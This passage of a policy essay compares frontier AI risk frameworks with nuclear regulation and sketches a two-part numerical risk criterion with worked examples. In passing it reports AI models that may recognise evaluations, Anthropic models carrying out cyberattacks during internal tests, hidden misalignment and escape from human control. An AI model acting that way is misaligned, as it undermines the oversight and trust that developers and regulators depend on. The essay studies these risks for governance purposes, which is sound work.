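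### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards

OpenAI used to have a qualitative risk ceiling. It had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", but it replaced that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangers beyond what people could do with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of this baseline. For models with dangerous capabilities, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened this requirement. The newsletter ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

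The same version lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. The news article *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this provision to competitive pressure. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

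The last condition slows a race to the bottom but does not stop it. If the least careful developer keeps lowering its standards, OpenAI can keep lowering its own, provided they stay higher. The condition about overall risk is a stronger restraint in principle, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and the baseline already includes the competitor's model.

In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold, so the company required stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The threshold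 depends on what a model can do, regardless of whether a competitor's model can do the same.

Meta's original framework was more explicitly marginal. Version 1.1 based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. If a person could do so with other tools, the model did not reach the highest threshold. In April 2026, Meta announced a broader and more rigorous version in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological threats, cybersecurity and loss of control.

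### The European code and California's law

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter contains an absolute test. A signatory must decide whether each systemic risk from a model and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, and may proceed only if they are. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

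The EU does not say how much risk is acceptable. Developers define their own tiers, mainly in terms of a model's capabilities, and justify them to the EU's AI Office. Applicants under the NRC's Part 53 also propose their own targets.

The code also has an incremental test, for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference has typically passed the full assessment already, and the developer must know enough about it to compare the two. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant capability tests, and the developer must not know of anything else likely to raise the risk. The developer can then skip some of the required work, such as evaluation by independent evaluators.

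This comparison is sounder than one with a careless competitor, because the reference model has to be safe as well as similar. It is also stricter than Region III, where the NRC will consider a very small increase in risk at a plant whose total risk it has not examined closely. The EU allows practically no increase over a model whose risk somebody has good reason to consider acceptable. The weakness is that if the developer set its tiers too loosely in the first assessment, the error carries over to every similar model.

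California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but sets no limit on risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk is partly marginal because it excludes information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Other companies' models do not count as such a source, so their releases cannot raise the baseline. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026).

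| Policy | Test of total risk | Baseline for comparison | Effect of a less careful competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Reports the remaining risk; recommends a strict test for the whole industry | Other companies' AI systems | No promise to delay; extra approval if the comparison is central |
| Google, April 2026 | Remaining risk must be acceptable in Google's judgement | No generative AI for misuse levels; other public models for release | Can support release or weaker security |
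| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise severe harm | Existing tools without frontier AI, such as those of 2021 | May relax safeguards on stated conditions |
| EU code, July 2025 | Each risk and the overall risk must be acceptable under the developer's criteria | A similar model with acceptable risk | Its model is a poor candidate for a safe reference |

### The case for marginal tests

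Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made an influential case for marginal analysis in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that researchers should compare the risk from models whose weights anyone can download with the risk from existing technology. For example, showing that a model gives a would-be attacker instructions that are already on the web is little evidence that restricting the model would make anyone safer. They found that most existing studies had not made this comparison.

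Anthropic and Google add that a company controls only its own contribution to risk. Google writes that some precautions protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones. If several equally capable models are available, a company that refuses to release another deprives its users of the benefits, while an attacker can still use the available models.

The argument is weakest for the most capable models. By definition, a model ahead of its competitors has no close substitute, so its release raises the baseline for everyone else. The argument also depends on whether the existing risk is unavoidable. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, but a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. If it does, another model that seemed to add no risk may become the easiest one to misuse.

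Anthropic's chief executive applies marginal reasoning to the company as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist, by developing safety methods, influencing competitors and informing the public. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field.

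He may be right, but the baseline is a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. The argument also offsets the risk from the company's models with benefits of a very different kind. The NRC does not accept unrelated offsets even within a single plant.

### The case for absolute tests

The public bears the total risk, however many companies contribute to it, and a marginal test can miss that total entirely. Anthropic accepts that the total matters, writing that from society's perspective "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

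Suppose that without AI the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack is one in 1,000. Four companies then release equally capable, poorly protected models, and the chance rises to five in 1,000. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each can truthfully report that it adds almost nothing, even though together they have raised the risk fivefold. Only the first company to release would have failed a marginal test, so the test rewards the others for waiting.

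The total risk can also rise gradually. If each new model increases the chance of an attack by 10 percent over the level its predecessors created, every release passes a test that allows a 10 percent increase, but the risk is 2.6 times the original after ten releases and nearly 11 times after 25. If the test instead used a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, the second release would fail because it would bring the total increase to 21 percent.

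When many AI models are already available, the risk from almost any new release looks negligible compared with the risk from all of them. In 1996, NRC staff rejected a nationwide test of plant requests, partly for a similar reason.

The difficulty with an absolute test is that no single developer can meet it for the whole industry. A plant owner can reduce its plant's total CDF, but in the example above, even a company that shut down would leave the yearly risk at five in 1,000. This is a good argument for making someone with authority over all four companies responsible for the total. Anthropic similarly writes that third parties governing all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry recommendations. The difficulty is a much weaker argument for having no limit on the total until then.

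### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed explicit limits on risk in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Unlike a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, a risk threshold sets how much harm is too much and how likely it may be. In their example, a model must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points, with both figures left unspecified. As worded, this is an incremental criterion that does not limit total risk.

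They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They also thought that regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to set the limits. The NRC's safety goals have that legitimacy because a regulator set them.

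Two papers from 2025 draw more directly on nuclear practice. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues used aviation and nuclear power as models. They wanted developers to state how much risk they would tolerate, then translate that tolerance into measurable signs of danger and matching precautions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues, uses a modified form of PRA to trace the paths from a model's capabilities to harm.

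These proposals borrow the nuclear industry's methods of analysis and its practice of stating in advance how much risk is tolerable. Unlike the chart in Regulatory Guide 1.174, none of them ties the permitted increase in risk to the total risk. Anthropic's policy and Google's framework do not refer to nuclear regulation, although both companies face the question the chart was meant to answer.

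## Writing a two-part risk criterion for AI models

A drafter adapting the NRC's chart for AI has to decide what to count, how much risk is too much, what to compare a new model with, who does the calculation, and how to treat results near a limit. The design choices below are inferences from nuclear practice, and the numbers in the sample criterion are invented.

### What to count

The NRC can set limits on accidents instead of deaths because analysts can estimate how many deaths an accident would cause. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the deaths that would result from an AI model giving a stranger correct advice about growing a pathogen. An AI criterion should therefore be based on the harm itself, such as an event that kills at least 1,000 people, with earlier events used as warning signs.

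The NRC's use of two measures, with stricter limits for the worse accident, carries over to AI models. An AI criterion would need stricter limits for events that could kill millions.

The natural unit for an AI risk criterion is everything one developer runs or has released. The nuclear unit, a single reactor, is a poor fit because under a limit on each model, a developer with ten models could carry ten times the risk of one that put the same abilities into a single model. The unit includes unreleased models because developers also use these internally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company's staff made heavy use of a model more capable than any it had released. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, covered AI agents used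 inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The NRC averages risk over a year, which suits a plant that operates for decades but made a seven-week hazard at Davis-Besse look small. An AI model may be in service for only a few months, so a developer could use the same averaging to justify a dangerous release. A better measure would be the yearly rate of harm while the model is available, without reducing it when that period is short. A model whose weights are public should count toward the developer's total risk indefinitely, because the developer cannot withdraw it.

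### Which harms belong to which developer

An accident at a nuclear plant clearly belongs to that plant's owner. Someone planning an attack with AI can choose among several companies' models, so an AI criterion needs a rule for attributing the harm. In the earlier example, four companies with equally capable models together raised the yearly chance of an attack from one in 1,000 to five in 1,000. The choice of rule determines whether anyone is responsible for the increase:

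| An attack counts towards a company's total if | Each company's total | Sum for the four |
|---|---|---|
| it would not have happened without that company's models | About zero | About zero |
| it would not have happened without advanced AI, and that company's models contributed | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 |

Under the second rule, the companies' totals add up to at least the true increase in risk, so limiting each company's total also limits the overall increase. However, a company that wins users from an equally dangerous competitor appears to add risk, even though overall risk has not risen.

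The limit on total risk also depends on how many companies there are. If each may reach one in 1,000, ten companies could together reach one in 100. A regulator would have to divide a fixed allowance among them and reduce each company's share when new ones entered. The NRC can mostly ignore this problem because reactors at different sites have different neighbours.

### The ceiling

The NRC's 0.1 percent rule lets a plant add 5 × 10^-7 per year to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. Applying the same figure to all 340 million Americans would permit 170 expected deaths a year. If each AI-assisted attack killed 10,000 people, the rule would permit one attack about every 59 years.

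Few regulators would accept that. The 0.1 percent rule protects individuals who live near one plant, and it is far too loose when the whole country is exposed to the same disaster. A criterion for AI can still follow the nuclear practice of choosing a tolerable level of harm first and deriving the technical limits from it. The frequency-consequence target for some new reactors, which requires worse events to be rarer, is a better model for AI than the health objectives.

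### The permitted increase

The NRC favors small steps mainly because they leave a chance to correct mistakes between changes. This reason applies even more strongly to AI, because a company may release several models a year and cannot always undo their effects.

Another of the NRC's reasons was that a PRA could not resolve changes in CDF much below 10^-6. AI risk estimates are much coarser, so an AI limit set at the smallest measurable change would be much higher and might allow a large increase in risk.

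An AI developer can follow the NRC and use the model being replaced as the baseline for a new one. A comparison with competitors' models would not show how the developer's own total risk is changing.

The developer will sometimes find that its baseline was wrong. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks after discovering an eleven-month gap in its automated filters. Such a correction should count towards the ceiling immediately, but not against the allowance for new releases. Counting it against the allowance would penalize the developer for checking its baseline, much as the NRC's 1997 draft discouraged fuller risk studies.

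### Who calculates, and what happens near a limit

Like a nuclear plant owner, an AI developer knows its own system best, since it holds the training records and usage logs. It also has the same interest in a favourable risk estimate. Reviewing the estimate is therefore as important as calculating it, and reviewers need a legal right to see the evidence.

The NRC's combination of blurred limits for its own staff and firm ones for self-approval suits AI for the same reasons.

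The criterion also needs a default for close results. When plant owners rank equipment by importance, the NRC generally expects them to treat a component as highly significant unless there is compelling evidence that it isn't. An AI regulator could similarly place a release in the stricter category whenever plausible risk estimates fall on both sides of a limit.

Having no fixed limit on the sum of very small risk increases has been tolerable for plants that request few changes, but it would be dangerous for a product that changes every few weeks. An AI criterion should therefore cap the total increase in risk across all changes.

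### A sample criterion

This criterion is an illustration with invented numbers.

1. An event counts if it kills at least 1,000 people, would probably not have happened without advanced AI, and involved a contribution from one of the developer's models.
2. The developer estimates the expected number of such events per year from all its models, including internal ones, and updates this total every six months.
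3. The ceiling on the total is 10^-3 per year.
4. Below the ceiling, the regulator gives a short review to a release that adds less than 10^-5 per year and a full, independent review to one that adds 10^-5 to 10^-4. It does not normally consider a larger increase.
5. The developer may approve a release itself if the increase is below 10^-6. This limit is firm, and the regulator recalculates a random sample of the results.
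6. All the increases in any 12 months, including self-approved ones, may add up to no more than 10^-4, measured with current methods from the models in service at the start.
7. A developer above the ceiling may release a model only with a related safety improvement that removes at least ten times the risk the model adds. It must also have a plan to get below the ceiling within a year.
8. Whatever the numbers, the developer keeps several independent safeguards, releases new models in stages and monitors their use.

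The limits in the fourth rule are 1 and 10 percent of the ceiling, as on the NRC's chart. The seventh rule is stricter than Region III, which does not require an offset. Software safeguards can usually be improved faster than a reactor can, so it's reasonable to ask for an improvement with each release.

### Three releases under the sample criterion

Developer A's total is 3 × 10^-4, two-thirds of it from biological attacks. Each year, two groups capable of a serious attempt seek help from its models. There is a 0.05 probability that the safeguards fail to stop a given group, and a 0.002 probability that the help then makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed.

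Developer A first plans a minor update that is slightly more helpful to attackers. Later it plans a clearly more capable model to replace the updated one.

| | Current model | Minor update | More capable model, old safeguards | More capable model, new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups per year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the help makes the attack succeed | 0.002 | 0.00208 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
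| Biological attacks per year | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 2.08 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-4 | 2.4 × 10^-4 |
| Other events per year | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-4 | 1.3 × 10^-4 |
| Total per year | 3.0 × 10^-4 | 3.08 × 10^-4 | 7.3 × 10^-4 | 3.7 × 10^-4 |
| Increase over the previous model | | 8 × 10^-6 | 4.2 × 10^-4 | 6.2 × 10^-5 |

The minor update adds 8 × 10^-6 and gets a short review.

With the old safeguards, the more capable model would more than double the developer's risk but keep the total under the ceiling, so it would pass a purely absolute test but fail the incremental one. With better safeguards, the increase falls to 6.2 × 10^-5, and the regulator can consider the release after a full review. If earlier releases that year had added 10^-5, the running total would be 8 × 10^-5, leaving room for two more updates like the first.

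This approval depends heavily on the estimated probability that the new safeguards fail. If the true probability were 0.03 instead of 0.02, the increase would be 1.8 × 10^-4 and the model would not qualify. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on how the developer tested the safeguards.

Developer B wants to release the same minor update, but its total is 2 × 10^-3, twice the ceiling. To release the update, the developer must also make an improvement that removes at least 8 × 10^-5, for example by strengthening its filters against requests about pathogens. Together, the two changes would lower the total by 7.2 × 10^-5, to about 1.93 × 10^-3. At that rate, Developer B would need 14 updates to get below the ceiling, so the one-year plan matters more than the condition on any single release.

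Refusing Developer B's update would not make anyone safer, because its existing models would stay in service. The regulator at Davis-Besse was in a similar position. A ceiling that applies only when someone asks for permission does not restrict a dangerous system that is already running, so the regulator must also be able to enforce the plan.

### Where the analogy is weak

A nuclear PRA depends on failure rates for separate parts, which come from years of experience at many plants. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern AI systems cannot easily be divided into such parts. Developers also change them through further training, and the systems may fail in ways the risk model does not include. Calculations based on the average time between failures are therefore insufficient.

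One advantage of AI is that developers can test a model far more often than anyone can test a reactor. If a model does nothing harmful in three million independent test sessions, developers can be 95 percent confident that it would do something harmful less than once in a million similar sessions. But a model that runs 100 million sessions a year could still do something harmful 100 times. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

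Attackers also adapt, unlike a generator that fails to start. Someone whose request is refused can reword it. If a safeguard stops 95 percent of attempts and an attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent. The 0.05 in the example must therefore be the probability that an attacker succeeds over all attempts, which is much harder to measure than the failure rate on a single attempt. Nuclear practice offers little help here because the NRC's health objectives exclude sabotage.

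Core damage is also a well-defined event that engineers have studied for decades. Some of the worst outcomes from AI, such as a model escaping human control, have never happened, and analysts disagree about how they would unfold. An estimate that covers the known routes to disaster may leave out the most important one, as the staff's estimate at Davis-Besse did.

These differences weaken the ceiling more than the limit on increases. Estimating total risk requires accounting for every route to harm, every developer's share and the absolute frequency of each attack, whereas a comparison between two similar models can leave out whatever affects both equally. This advantage disappears if the new model can do something dangerous that its predecessor could not do at all.

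### What AI risk estimation can do

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method for estimating absolute risk despite the lack of failure data. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's features, including its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace how each feature could lead to harm in society, and work backwards from possible harms to the features that might cause them. They break complicated scenarios into smaller steps and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

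The results are bands rather than exact probabilities, with each band covering, for example, a factor of ten in likelihood or severity. This is sensible because the assessors have too little history to justify more precision. In a two-part criterion, a band may be enough to show whether a developer is far below the ceiling, but it can be too wide to show increases in risk. Developer A's total stays between 10^-4 and 10^-3 in all four columns of the table, so a regulator who saw only the band would miss every increase, including the one that more than doubled the risk.

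Developers therefore need to measure increases by direct comparison. Developer A's minor update raises the risk of biological attack by 4 percent. If the old risk could be anywhere from 10^-4 to 10^-3, the increase is between 4 × 10^-6 and 4 × 10^-5. Under the default for close results, the release would need a full review. The developer could avoid the review only by narrowing its estimate of the old risk.

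Even the 4 percent would be difficult to establish. Suppose 50 percent of volunteers can complete a harmless laboratory task with the old model and 52 percent can with the new one. A trial would need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Automated tests are much cheaper, but the link between their scores and what attackers can do is less certain. They can also become too easy to measure how much a new model has improved. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this had happened to the company's best task-based tests for automated research.

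Wide uncertainty also makes the NRC's use of the mean less suitable. Suppose an expert's median estimate of an event's frequency is 10^-5 per year, with a 5 percent chance that the true rate is above 10^-3. If the uncertainty is lognormal, as nuclear analysts often assume, the mean is about 5 × 10^-4. That is 50 times the median, and it depends almost entirely on how the expert imagines the worst cases. A regulator would learn more from the expert's uncertainty range and the reasons for its upper end than from the mean.

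### METR's reviews of a claim about total risk

METR has checked parts of Anthropic's August report in unusual detail, including the "low" rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its experience shows how hard such a claim is to confirm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance that the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

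Under a two-part criterion, a developer should have to explain why its total risk is below the ceiling, so that reviewers know which releases would require a new assessment. If the total is low because the model has limited ability, that conclusion may fail as soon as the developer trains a more capable model. A conclusion based on strong safeguards might survive an upgrade.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that appear only in that version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

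METR had much more access for its next project, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but this did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster, so readers can check only part of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

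METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, the sign Anthropic looks for is a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the period before AI sped up the work, and the company believed its models had not reached it. An outside reviewer could therefore agree with the developer about the overall risk and still doubt its answer to the narrower, supposedly more measurable question of whether its models had crossed a threshold.

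NRC reviewers also disagree with owners, as they did at Monticello, but unlike METR, they can require answers and decide the result. An AI regulator with legal access could see evidence that is redacted for the public, but it would still have to interpret that evidence without an agreed method.

### Criteria without reliable frequencies

A drafter who distrusts frequencies could keep the two-part structure but use ordered levels of risk instead. For example, the criterion might allow a developer to release a model only if its total risk was "low" or below, and require outside approval for any release that raised the total risk to a higher level.

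Rating risk by level is easy to understand, but it doesn't show increases within a level. An earlier assessment by Anthropic, for example, rated one model's overall risk "very low, but higher than" that of previous models. If each level covers a factor of ten, the risk could rise ninefold without changing the rating. Levels also cannot be added up, so the developer cannot keep a running total of such increases. The developer could partly fix this by ranking each new model against every earlier model in the same level and requiring a full review after a set number of increases.

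A risk level can also rise either because a model became more dangerous or because its developer discovered an existing danger. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of security incidents, after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The rating rose at least partly because the company had learned more about its models' behaviour. A criterion based on levels should record the cause of each rise, because the discovery of an existing danger doesn't count as an increase from a release.

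Capability thresholds are another substitute. They resemble the CDF ceiling because they limit something that comes before the harm. The sample criterion shows how a regulator might derive one. Developer A's other threats use 10^-4 of the ceiling, which leaves 9 × 10^-4 for biological attacks. With two groups a year and safeguards that fail 5 percent of the time, the help can make an attack succeed with a probability of at most:

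9 × 10^-4 ÷ (2 × 0.05) = 0.009.

If the safeguards failed only 2 percent of the time, the limit would be 0.0225. A capability threshold therefore makes sense only together with a stated level of protection. The regulator would still need a test to show when a model had reached 0.009. The calculation is only as accurate as the guesses it uses, but it makes them visible, unlike a threshold chosen by intuition.

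A third approach is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August report is organised much like one. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the list of threats is sufficient. Some claims are about how likely a kind of misalignment is, and others are about whether the company would probably prevent the harm.

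An incremental test could work with such a document. For a minor update, the developer would show which claims the new model affected. If it affected none, a short review would be enough. If it weakened a claim that supported several others, the developer would have to redo the case. The claim about covert capabilities is an example, because the fact that the company has not observed serious misalignment is reassuring only if its models could not easily hide it.

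A safety case can use evidence that nobody knows how to turn into a frequency. But there is no agreed way to combine judgments like "somewhat unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated," so two careful readers can accept every claim and still disagree about the total risk. A safety case also sets no limit on how many claims can be slightly weakened.

A regulator could combine these approaches, using safety cases to decide on releases, capability tests to detect when a safety case is out of date, and frequency bands to compare developers.

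### The objection about false precision

A critic could argue that a numerical criterion would be worse than admitting ignorance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) provides much of the support for this argument. Cotra writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to escape or weaken human control. Developers report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, and worries that talk of auditing and verification goes beyond what the science can support.

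The problem Cotra described in outside evaluation also affects numerical limits. If nobody can tell whether a risk is 10^-4 or 10^-2, a developer can choose assumptions that put the estimate below 10^-3, and the result will look more scientific than the guess it came from. Staff may then refine the number instead of looking for dangers it leaves out. The nuclear record gives this objection some support. At Davis-Besse, some officials accepted the delay largely because of a risk estimate that covered the wrong kind of damage.

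A developer that calls its risk "low" has also made an estimate, but nobody can prove it wrong. If the developer publishes a figure of 10^-4 with its assumptions, a critic can point to the safeguard test that seems too optimistic and calculate how much it affects the result. Wide uncertainty bands also reduce the danger of false precision because they show how little the assessors know.

This reply is a convincing reason to make and publish estimates, but a much weaker reason to base release decisions on them. Publishing a wrong estimate does little harm, and later evidence can correct it. But if a developer can meet a limit by changing its assumptions, the limit may permit a dangerous model and give everyone an excuse for having permitted it. Until independent teams using the same evidence regularly arrive at similar bands, it would be safer to use the estimates to block a release or trigger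 a closer review, but never as the sole basis for approving one.
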